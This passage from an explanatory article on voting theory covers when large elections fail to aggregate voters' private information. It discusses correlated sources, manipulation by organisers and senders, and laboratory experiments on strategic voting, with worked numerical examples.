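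The voting threshold makes no difference, apart from unanimity. In Example 2, the strategy (0, 0.7) works under simple majority. Under a two-thirds rule, voters can take each entry's difference from one half, halve it and add it to two thirds. This gives (0.42, 0.77), and A gets 69.7% in H and 62.7% in L. In a large electorate, approval voting, where voters may support several options, and other rules that add up points succeed exactly when ordinary voting does. Barelli and colleagues note that procedures with several rounds can succeed more often.

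With two states and two options, a good strategy always exists, because two different signal distributions can always be separated. Models with two states can therefore hide the problem. Suppose that the incumbent is twice as likely to be far left as far right, and a theorist merges both extremes into one state in which A, replacing her, is better. The average share of "left" impressions is 60% in the merged state and 50% if she is moderate. If voters choose A with probability 0.9 after "left" and never after "right", A appears to get 54% of the vote when she is extreme and 45% when she is moderate, so the better option seems to win in both states. But A actually gets 72% if she is far left and 18% if she is far right, so voters keep a far-right incumbent. The two-state theorems don't apply, because the signals are not independent given the merged state.

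An ordered range of states, such as the risk levels of a virus, causes no difficulty if a better state makes high signals more likely and the preferred option switches only once along the scale. Decisions on several issues are harder. In *On the Possibility of Information Aggregation in Large Elections*, Barelli, Bhattacharya and Siga (2017) consider a country voting on whether to leave a trade zone. Each voter has evidence about trade and growth, about immigration, or about how much immigrants contribute to the economy. If immigrants' contribution changes how voters would weigh growth against immigration, the boundary between states where leaving is better and states where staying is better is curved. No strategy can follow a curved boundary, so the election will produce the wrong result in some states near it.

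### Shared sources

Voters who repeat a single source can create the same problem. Suppose the states H and L are equally likely, and each voter has a signal that is right with probability 0.6. For 20% of voters, the signal is one newspaper's verdict. The others have independent signals.

| State and newspaper | Voters with signal h |
|---|---|
| H, newspaper right | 68% |
| L, newspaper wrong | 52% |
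| H, newspaper wrong | 48% |
| L, newspaper right | 32% |

If everybody votes informatively, the majority is right only when the newspaper is right. Fidelity is then about 0.6 in an electorate of a million, whereas it would be nearly 1 with independent signals. No strategy elects the better option in all four cases, because the better option alternates between A and R down the table, starting with A. Voters can raise fidelity to 0.8, the highest possible in a large electorate, by playing (0, 0.8), which makes A win only in the case in the first row.

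The danger depends on how many voters repeat the source. Informative voting still works in a large electorate if their share is below

1 − 1 ÷ (2 × accuracy),

which is about 17% at accuracy 0.6 and 37.5% at accuracy 0.8. The source may equally be a well-connected person whose opinion many friends adopt. If everyone repeated one of five equally popular and independent sources, an electorate of any size would be no better than a committee of five, with a fidelity of about 0.68.

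Correlation does less harm when voters know where their signals come from than when they mistake second-hand evidence for their own. In the example, the newspaper's readers could toss a coin to choose their vote, or abstain, and leave the decision to the other voters. If they toss coins, the right option gets 58% of the vote in both states.

### Doubt about the quality of the signals

The alternating pattern also appears in Mandler's model, where voters are unsure how reliable their signals are. Suppose signals are normally right with probability 0.8, but there is a 1% chance that they are misleading and right with probability only 0.4. The two states are equally likely, and all voters are contingent with payoffs of 1 and 0. The share of voters who receive an h signal is 80% in state H and 20% in state L when signals are normal, but 40% in H and 60% in L when they are misleading.

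Barelli and colleagues point out that no strategy selects the better option in all four cases, but this alone reduces fidelity very little. A large electorate has an equilibrium close to (0, 0.71), which selects the worse option only in state H with misleading signals and has a fidelity of 0.995.

The serious danger is another equilibrium, in which everybody votes against her signal.

1. With normal signals, the right option gets about 20% of the vote. With misleading signals, it gets about 60%.
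2. A tie is much more likely at 60% than at 20%. With 101 voters, a tie is several million to one evidence that the signals are misleading, even after allowing for the 1% prior.
3. If the signals are misleading, an h is evidence for state L, at odds of 3 to 2.
4. A voter with an h therefore does best to vote R, and a voter with an l does best to vote A, as everybody else is doing.

With 31 or more voters, it is a Nash equilibrium for everyone to vote against their signal. In a large electorate, the wrong option then wins whenever the signals are normal, so fidelity is about 0.01. Voters don't need unusual expectations about each other to vote this way. If all the others followed their signals, a tie among them would be the same evidence that the signals are misleading, and the remaining voter would still want to vote against hers.

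This example assumes that voters reason about being pivotal even though, with 1,001 voters, the chance of a tie is less than one in a trillion. A tiny preference for voting honestly would be enough to restore informative voting and a fidelity of 0.99. The voters could also avoid this outcome by switching together, since they would all gain. The result is therefore more worrying for committees of a few dozen people who take the chance of a tie seriously than for national elections.

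### Doubt about the other voters' preferences

Feddersen and Pesendorfer's positive theorem generally fails when voters are unsure how preferences are distributed. The earlier hiring example can show why. In that example, each voter has their own minimum standard for the candidate's quality, and the chance of signal h equals that quality.

Now suppose a tenth of the electorate are predetermined voters. They are either all friendly or all unfriendly, with equal probability, and nobody else knows which. If everyone knew the candidate's quality, a simple majority would accept the candidate when that quality was above 0.44 if the predetermined voters were friendly, or above 0.56 if they were unfriendly.

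If voters know which group is present, a tie implies a single quality, as before. If they don't, a tie could mean either a weak candidate with a friendly group or a strong candidate with an unfriendly one. In equilibrium the two possible qualities are 0.26 and 0.74. These are so far apart that a voter's own signal still changes her estimate of the quality, which is 0.62 after h and 0.38 after l. The 23% of contingent voters whose bars lie between these estimates follow their signals, and this share doesn't shrink as the electorate grows.

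| Predetermined voters | Informed majority accepts above | Strategic voters accept above | Fidelity, strategic | Fidelity, sincere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, friendly or unfriendly | 0.44 or 0.56 | 0.26 or 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| 1%, friendly or unfriendly | 0.495 or 0.505 | 0.39 or 0.61 | 0.90 | 0.99 |

*Limits for a very large electorate. The first number in each pair applies when the predetermined voters are friendly.*

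When strategic voters are uncertain about 1% of the electorate, the election reaches the wrong decision on a tenth of candidates. They accept too many weak candidates when the friendly voters are present and reject too many good ones when the unfriendly voters are present. Sincere voters do better because more of them use their signals, which makes the result depend more on the candidate's quality.

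If all contingent voters in this example voted informatively, A's share among them would equal the candidate's quality, and the election would match the informed majority in every case. But a voter with a bar of 0.9 doesn't want to accept a candidate just because one interview went well. The voters no longer have identical payoffs, so a good strategy doesn't guarantee a good equilibrium. In a model of party competition, Gul and Pesendorfer (2004), in *Partisan Politics and Aggregation Failure with Ignorant Voters*, likewise find that ignorance of the parties' policies is harmless in a large election if voters know the distribution of preferences. When they don't, parties may fail to choose the policy the median voter favours. Honest opinion polls may therefore matter as much as information about the candidates.

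### An organiser who chooses the turnout

Someone who knows the state but wants A to win regardless may be able to exploit pivotal reasoning. In *Manipulated Electorates and Information Aggregation*, Ekmekci and Lauermann (2014) study an organiser who recruits voters at a cost. The voters all want the option that suits the state, and each has a private signal but doesn't know how many others are voting. As the cost of recruitment approaches zero, there are equilibria in which a perfectly informed organiser's preferred option wins in both states.

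Suppose signals are right with probability 0.8 and the organiser recruits about 1,000 voters in state H but 20,000 in state L. If voters always choose A after h and choose it half the time after l, A gets 90% of the vote in state H and 60% in state L, so it wins in both.

A voter with signal l has evidence favoring state L by 80 to 1. Her signal contributes 4 to 1, and her invitation contributes 20 to 1 because she was much more likely to receive one in that state. But a tie can be strong enough evidence for H to cancel these odds. In Myerson's model of random electorates, the chance of a tie shrinks approximately like exp(−0.4N) when the majority's share is 90% and exp(−0.02N) when it is 60%. A tie is therefore about as unlikely with a 60% majority among 20,000 voters as with a 90% majority among 1,000. A slight change in how often voters choose A after l can make a tie 80 times as likely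 in state H as in state L. The voter is then indifferent, so she is willing to randomize.

This works only if voters don't know the turnout before voting, because turnout would reveal the state. It also depends on which equilibrium voters play, since Myerson showed that one that selects the better option exists even when turnout differs between the states. Ekmekci and Lauermann's later version, published in 2020, shows how the results of large elections vary with the pattern of turnout.

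### Persuasion through a state of confusion

An outsider may instead leave turnout alone and send the voters extra information. Heese and Lauermann (2019), in *Persuasion and Information Aggregation in Elections*, prove that private messages that are correlated across voters can produce any result, including the wrong option in both states. Public announcements and independent private messages do not change the result of a large election. A public announcement only shifts everyone's prior, and in equilibrium a large electorate chooses well from any prior that leaves some doubt. Independent private messages only give voters more signals.

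Suppose 20% of 201 voters are friendly, 20% are unfriendly, and the rest are contingent, with cut-offs spread evenly between 0 and 1. The states are equally likely, and each voter has a private signal that is right with probability 0.8. The sender announces in advance how it will choose its messages.

- With probability 99%, it tells every voter the true state.
- With probability 1%, it sends almost everyone a blank message. Each voter has one chance in 10,000 of getting a message that names the wrong state instead.

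In one equilibrium, contingent voters believe the opposite of any message that names a state.

| | A's share in H | A's share in L |
|---|---|---|
| True messages (99%) | 20% | 80% |
| Blank messages (1%) | 61% | 39% |

A voter who reads "the state is H" starts out almost certain it is true. But her vote matters only in a tie, so she considers when a tie is likely. With true messages the election is lopsided, while with blank messages voters have only their own signals and the result is fairly close. A tie is therefore about 10^17 times as likely with blank messages. If the messages are mostly blank, hers is one of the rare false ones, and the state is L. All contingent voters reason this way, so R wins in state H and A wins in state L. Fidelity is about 0.01, although the sender nearly always tells the truth.

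In *The Bayes Correlated Equilibria of Large Elections*, an early draft of the same work, Heese and Lauermann call the rare case a "state-of-confusion". The draft also covers a sender who supplies all the voters' information.

The sender doesn't need to know the voters' preferences, their prior or the quality of their signals. Heese and Lauermann extend the result to supermajority rules and to a continuous range of states. In one of their numerical examples, a sender gets its favoured option from a group of 11 voters with probability 93%. In another, with 199 voters, manipulation works almost every time even though 40% vote sincerely. If everybody voted sincerely in the example with 201 voters, they would take the message at face value and almost always choose correctly.

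The good equilibrium also survives, because voters can behave almost as if the messages didn't exist. Heese and Lauermann think the manipulated equilibrium is more plausible, because a voter who receives a message naming a state only has to interpret it as if she were in the confused case, and this remains her best response even if the others vote somewhat differently than she expects. If voters might have other information, an outside observer who knows only their own signals can't rule out any result.

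### A chair who reports to a committee

The sender in this scheme must sometimes send blank messages when it would rather send its usual ones. Heese and Lauermann show that it is enough for the sender to be committed to its announced plan with a small probability, which can shrink towards zero as the electorate grows.

*Going Public* (Du, Li and Xu, 2026) studies the case where that power is missing altogether. A committee's chair chooses a test publicly, sees the result privately, and may then propose a project, which goes ahead if enough members accept. She can say anything she likes about the result. Once she decides to propose, she wants as many votes as possible, so in private she will tell each member whatever is most likely to persuade that member. The members understand this, so they learn nothing from her message except that she proposed the project. Du and colleagues prove that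 the chair can achieve any outcome with public messages that she can achieve with private ones.

Public messages are sometimes strictly better for the chair than private ones. Suppose a project passes if either of two members votes for it, and the chair gains from it in either state. One member gains 1 in state H and loses 2 in state L, and the other gains 1 in L and loses 2 in H. If the states are equally likely, neither will vote for the project. In private, the chair would tell each member that the state is the one in which that member gains, so neither would believe her. In public, announcing either state would win one vote and lose the other, so she has no reason to lie. She names the true state, the member who gains in it votes for the project, and it passes. Du and colleagues show that when payoffs are linear in the state, public messages are strictly better only if the committee contains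 two members who each share some interests with the chair but whose interests conflict with each other. They contrast this with earlier work on senders who can fully commit to their messages, for whom private communication is better.

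## What people do in voting experiments

Economists test strategic voting by paying subjects, usually students, to vote in small groups. Typically, the subjects try to work out which of two jars the experimenter has chosen. The jar is the state, and the ball that each subject privately draws from it is her signal, so the experimenter knows the right answer and what every voter has seen. Average votes usually shift as the theory predicts when the voting rule changes. But when experimenters test individuals separately, most subjects don't reason about the case in which their vote is decisive.

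### Laboratory juries

Serena Guarnaschelli, Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey ran the first test of the jury theory in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000). Their juries had three or six members, decided by majority or unanimity, and sometimes held a straw poll first. Each signal was right with probability 0.7. In the symmetric equilibrium under unanimity without a poll, jurors with an innocent signal vote guilty 31% of the time in a jury of three and 65% in a jury of six. The subjects did so 36% and 48% of the time. Under majority rule, where the theory predicts that jurors follow their signals, most subjects did.

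The verdicts fitted the theory less well, because unanimity convicted fewer innocent defendants than majority rule, not more.

Guarnaschelli and her co-authors explain both results with quantal response equilibrium, a model in which voters sometimes make mistakes and allow for one another's mistakes. In this model, a voter chooses the better vote more often the more she gains from it. A cruder calculation shows how mistakes can reverse the ranking of the two rules. Suppose six jurors aim for the equilibrium strategy, but each marks the wrong box one time in five. Under unanimity, they convict about 8% of innocent defendants instead of 19%, because one mistaken vote to acquit blocks a conviction. If four votes are enough to convict, they convict 15% of innocent defendants instead of 7%.

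Real jurors don't know exactly how accurate their evidence is. In *Jury Voting without Objective Probability*, Li and Suzuki (2015) compared majority and unanimity rules without telling subjects the signal probabilities. The subjects still voted strategically, as in earlier experiments.

### Uninformed voters who abstain or offset partisans

The swing voter's curse predicts that uninformed voters will leave the decision to informed ones and will vote against any partisan lead. *The Swing Voter's Curse in the Laboratory* tested this in groups with seven contingent voters. In *Information and Pivotal Voter Models in Large Laboratory Elections* (2007), the same experimenters, Battaglini, Morton and Palfrey, used larger groups with 17 or 21 contingent voters. Each voter learned the state for certain with probability 0.25 and otherwise knew only the prior. The experimenters added zero, six or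 twelve partisan votes for A.

The table shows what the uninformed voters did in the groups of 21, with the equilibrium prediction in brackets.

| Prior of H | Friendly votes | Vote A | Vote R | Abstain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0 | 9% (0) | 9% (0) | 83% (100) |
| 1/2 | 6 | 20% (0) | 42% (33) | 38% (67) |
| 1/2 | 12 | 21% (0) | 48% (69) | 31% (31) |
| 5/9 | 0 | 10% (0) | 2% (0) | 88% (100) |
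| 5/9 | 6 | 11% (0) | 35% (32) | 54% (68) |
| 5/9 | 12 | 18% (0) | 62% (69) | 21% (31) |

The rows with a prior of 5/9 are the stronger test, because a voter who backs the more likely option would vote A there regardless of the number of partisans. Instead, most uninformed voters abstained when there were no partisans, and most voted R when there were twelve.

The groups still made many more mistakes than the theory predicts. With no partisans, they were almost always right. With twelve friendly votes and equal priors, they were right in only 39% of elections, compared with at least 93% under equilibrium play. All the errors in that condition came in one of the two states, which happened to come up in 15 of the 20 elections.

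The votes in the table explain why. In a group of 21, about 16 voters are uninformed and 5 are informed. In state L, at the observed frequencies, A gets about 15 votes, 12 from partisans and 3 from uninformed voters, and R gets about 13. At the predicted frequencies, R would win by 16 to 12. R loses because some uninformed voters vote for A and too few vote for R to offset the partisans. So behaviour that looks close to equilibrium on average can still produce the wrong winner.

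### Compulsory and voluntary voting

Krishna and Morgan's theory predicts that people will not vote against their signals if they can abstain. Bhattacharya, Duffy and Kim (2014) tested this in *Compulsory versus Voluntary Voting*, using groups of nine, majority rule and the signals of Example 1. In equilibrium, voters who see h should vote R 16% of the time when voting is compulsory. When voting is voluntary and free, everyone who sees l should vote, 54% of those who see h should vote, and nobody should vote against their signal. Turnout should be lower if voting has a cost.

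The subjects behaved much as predicted. They almost never voted against their signals when voting was voluntary, and did so significantly more often when it was compulsory. Voters with the stronger signal, l, turned out more than those with the weaker one, and a voting cost reduced turnout for both. But the subjects voted more often than predicted, with or without a cost.

All three procedures gave the right result 85 to 90% of the time, and the differences between them were not statistically significant. Group accuracy is a weak test of whether people vote strategically, because with these signals nine voters who all follow their signals reach a fidelity of 0.87 and the compulsory-voting equilibrium reaches 0.90. Evidence of strategic voting has to come from how people vote after each signal.

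### Discussion before the vote

Jacob Goeree and Leeat Yariv (2011) had groups of nine vote under simple majority, a two-thirds majority or unanimity, with or without discussing first. The voters' signals, too, were right with probability 0.7. Without discussion, the results differed between rules in the direction the theory predicts. In theory, when a jury of nine strategic voters needs unanimity to convict, those with innocent signals vote guilty 77% of the time, and the jury reaches the right verdict with probability only about 0.66.

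When subjects could send messages, the differences between the rules shrank and groups made better decisions under all of them. Nine jurors who pool their signals honestly and vote together can reach a fidelity of 0.90 under any of the rules, so discussion can improve decisions most under unanimity. This agrees with Gerardi and Yariv's theorem that discussion makes most voting rules equivalent.

The subjects were also more honest than theorists might expect. Some groups had conflicting interests, which in theory gives people a reason to mislead one another, but subjects consistently revealed their signals in their messages. Perhaps they dislike lying or don't work out when a lie would help them. Committee members with more at stake than a few dollars might be less candid.

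### Voting alongside computers

These experiments don't show that individuals reason about ties, because subjects may vote against their signals or abstain for other reasons. When a jury must be unanimous, a juror with an innocent signal may vote guilty because she doesn't want to decide the verdict alone. A voter may also abstain out of a habit of deferring to experts. Rebecca Morton and Jean-Robert Tyran gave some subjects better signals than others and found that the less informed sometimes abstained more than equilibrium predicts. They suggested that a norm of deference was the cause.

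A subject might also vote her signal because she expects the others to vote strangely, even if she reasons correctly about ties. Esponda and Vespa (2014), in *Hypothetical Thinking and Information Extraction in the Laboratory*, therefore replaced the other voters with computers and told each subject exactly how the computers would vote. An earlier version, *Hypothetical Thinking and Information Extraction* (Esponda and Vespa, 2012), gives the design and the results for each treatment.

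Suppose a jar has six red balls and four blue ones. The experimenter draws a ball and hides it from the subject. The subject and two computers vote on its colour by simple majority, and she earns $2 if the majority is right. The computers see the ball. If it is red, both vote Red. If it is blue, each votes Blue with some probability, say one half.

The voter should always vote Blue, because her vote can change the result only if the ball is blue. If it is red, the computers' votes already decide the result. A sincere voter would instead vote Red, since six of the ten balls are red.

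- Voting Red wins if the ball is red, or if it is blue and both computers vote Blue: 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.7.
- Voting Blue wins if the ball is red, or if it is blue and at least one computer votes Blue: 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.9.

To see this, the subject only has to notice that the computers all vote the same way whenever the ball is red. She doesn't need to use Bayes' rule or guess about other people.

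After many rounds without feedback, 79% of the subjects still failed to vote strategically. With detailed feedback after every round, 50% failed. Hints about when a vote matters didn't remove the mistake either.

In a second treatment, new subjects saw the computers' votes before casting their own. If one computer has voted Red and the other Blue, the ball must be blue. Only 22% of subjects failed to work this out. The experimenters then gave the rest the original task, in which they voted without seeing the computers' votes, and 79% of them failed. So most people who can learn from a tie they see can't do so when they have to imagine it.

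Dekel and Piccione showed that voting in sequence needn't change how strategic voters behave. If people find it hard to imagine a tie, though, letting them see earlier votes should improve their voting. But Esponda and Vespa cite a 2008 experiment by Nageeb Ali and co-authors that found few differences in average behaviour between simultaneous and sequential jury votes. Perhaps the computers' votes were easier to interpret than those of human voters, who make mistakes.

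In *Essays in Experimental Economics*, Ward reaches a less pessimistic conclusion about jury games. Many subjects behaved as if they took account of ties in several variations of the game, but they largely failed to do so in another. Ward suggests that the unusual strategies in that version may have made it harder to draw conclusions from a tie.

### Three explanations of the mistakes

Noisy best responses are one explanation. The other two concern specific errors of reasoning.

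Erik Eyster and Matthew Rabin proposed cursed equilibrium in 2005. A cursed voter correctly predicts how often the others vote each way, but neglects the link between their votes and their private information. She puts weight χ, a number between 0 and 1, on the others' votes being unrelated to the state, and weight 1 − χ on the correct relationship. When χ = 0, this is ordinary Nash equilibrium. When χ = 1, she infers nothing about the state from a tie, so she votes sincerely.

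Eyster and Rabin used this model to explain the errors in the laboratory juries, where partial neglect makes jurors less willing to vote guilty against their signals. In a jury with signals of accuracy 0.7, a juror with an innocent signal is undecided when the others' guilty votes together multiply the odds of guilt by

2.33 × (1 − 0.6χ) ÷ (1 − 1.4χ).

At χ = 0.41 this is 4.1. Jurors in a jury of six then vote guilty after an innocent signal 48% of the time, the same rate as the subjects. But with the same χ, jurors in a jury of three would do so only 8% of the time, while the subjects did so 36% of the time. Neglect alone therefore can't explain both results. Noise explains them better, because an undecided juror who errs at random votes each way about equally often, and in both juries the subjects' frequencies were closer to one half than the equilibrium frequencies were.

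The third explanation is that people fail to think through hypothetical events, whether or not anyone has private information. A third treatment by Esponda and Vespa separates this from cursedness by making the computers' votes independent of the ball's color. The first computer votes Red with a fixed probability, and the second always votes Red if the first voted Blue, so there is always at least one Red vote. The subject wins if at least one vote matches the ball. She wins whenever the ball is red, however she votes, so she should vote Blue in case it is blue. Cursed voters would get this right, because the computers' votes carry no information about the ball for them to neglect, but 65% of subjects got it wrong.

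| Treatment | What a fully cursed voter would do | Subjects who failed |
|---|---|---|
| Computers know the colour, votes hidden | Fail | 79% |
| Computers know the colour, votes shown first | Fail | 22% |
| Computers know nothing, votes hidden | Succeed | 65% |

*The first row is the version without feedback.*

The failures depend on whether the votes are hidden, not on whether the computers have information. This is evidence against cursed equilibrium as the main explanation, although some subjects may also neglect the link between votes and information.

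Noise is harder to rule out. In the example with six red balls, the right vote is worth an extra 40 cents on average when the votes are hidden and an extra $2 when the subject has seen a tie. Noisy voters would therefore also make fewer mistakes after seeing a tie. But someone who only errs at random chooses the worse vote less than half the time, and her mistakes have no pattern. In their online appendix, Esponda and Vespa found two main types of behaviour among the subjects who failed, which suggests that the mistakes weren't only random. Sincere voting doesn't explain all of them, so theorists who treat every non-strategic voter as sincere are also simplifying.

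Aina, Amelio and Bruett studied how people update their beliefs outside elections. Their subjects treated hypothetical signals as less informative than real ones, and had particular trouble with asymmetric signals, which make the possible cases harder to compare. The signals in Examples 1 and 2 are asymmetric, so voters in those elections most need to reason about ties and may also find this reasoning hardest.

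### Voters who learn from limited data

Voters might also make mistakes because they have too little data to use all their information. In *Cross-Validation Equilibrium*, Spiegler and Waizmann (2026) model players who rely on a machine-learning tool, trained on noisy data about past results, to predict how well each choice will turn out. The tool either makes a separate prediction for each signal or pools the data from all signals, depending on which method predicts new cases better. Pooling ignores a real difference between the signals, but it averages out noise. Since the players' choices generate the data, their behaviour and the tool's predictions must be consistent with each other.

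In one example, two voters decide on a reform by unanimity. The reform is worth 1 to each voter in state H and −5/8 in state L, the states are equally likely, and signals are right two times in three. In the better Nash equilibrium, voters always support the reform after a good signal and half the time after a bad one. With a certain amount of noise in the data, they support it 59% of the time after a bad signal. This raises the probability that the reform passes from 0.69 to 0.75 in state H, but also from 0.44 to 0.53 in state L.

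The extra support comes from pooling. On average over both signals, voting for the reform looks worthwhile, so a voter whose tool pools the data supports the reform even after a bad signal. If the tool had to make a separate prediction for each signal, she would support it half the time, as in the Nash equilibrium. Noise also removes the bad equilibrium in which both voters always reject the reform, because noisy data sometimes make it look good and someone votes for it.

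Noisy data can't explain the mistakes of subjects who voted alongside computers, because those subjects knew the computers' rules exactly. The model is better suited to people who learn from experience how a committee's votes turn out. It treats coarse thinking as a sensible response to scarce data, so coarse thinking should become rarer as voters gain experience. Cursed equilibrium doesn't predict this decline, because χ is fixed. In the noisy-data model, the players' behaviour approaches a Nash equilibrium as the noise disappears, provided the tool can treat every signal separately.

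### Courts and elections

Outside the laboratory, researchers rarely know what each voter has seen or which option was right. Nobody can count mistaken convictions directly, for example, because courts don't learn whether defendants were guilty. Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel's *The American Jury* (1966) found that the side with a majority on the first ballot won in about nine trials out of ten. In most trials, then, the jury takes a first vote, discusses the case, and unanimously reaches the verdict that the majority favored. This looks more like Coughlan's jury with a straw poll than like twelve people voting once without talking.

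Matias Iaryczower and Matthew Shum (2012) fitted a voting model to US Supreme Court decisions and estimated that information about the case changed a justice's initial leaning 44% of the time. This suggests that even ideological judges use private signals. But the model assumes that the justices vote strategically, so the estimate can't be evidence that they do.

Surveys and historical data on elections show that better-informed people vote more, as the swing voter's curse predicts. David Dreyer Lassen (2005) came closer to showing cause and effect by studying a Copenhagen referendum on a reform that some districts had already tried. Battaglini and colleagues point out that simpler theories predict the same pattern, for example if people enjoy voting more when they are sure of their choice. Other field evidence fits the theory less well. Bhattacharya and colleagues cite findings that rational-choice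 theories explain turnout poorly and that unrelated events such as shark attacks affect how people vote.

### From nine voters to a million

The largest of these laboratory elections had 33 votes, including the partisans. In a group of nine playing the compulsory-voting equilibrium with the signals of Example 1, the other eight voters tie about one time in eight. Over many rounds, a subject sees her vote decide the result several times and can learn from it, whereas a voter in a national election will probably never cast a deciding vote.

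The models of individual behaviour also make odd predictions for large elections. Suppose a noisy voter errs 10% of the time when the right vote is worth 20 cents more than the wrong one. In the usual version of the model, she would err almost half the time if the difference were a hundredth of a cent, which is a high estimate for a single vote in a large electorate. Millions of voters don't choose at random, so they must have other reasons for their choices, such as wanting to express an honest opinion. We can therefore learn little from small-group experiments about why people in mass elections vote as they do.

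In Example 2, slightly more than a sixth of a large electorate can correct the bias by voting strategically, which means always voting R. This is also the best choice for anyone who reasons about ties. In Esponda and Vespa's experiment, 21% of subjects voted strategically without feedback, a share that would be enough. If 21% of 101 voters are strategic, fidelity is about 0.86.

Random mistakes do little harm to a large electorate under simple majority, because they move A's expected share towards one half but not past it. Under other thresholds, they can change the winner. In the 2:3:5 electorate with a 60% rule, the adjusted strategy gives A an expected share of 62% in state H. If more than a sixth of all voters marked their ballots at random, that share would fall below 60%, and A would lose in the state where it should win.
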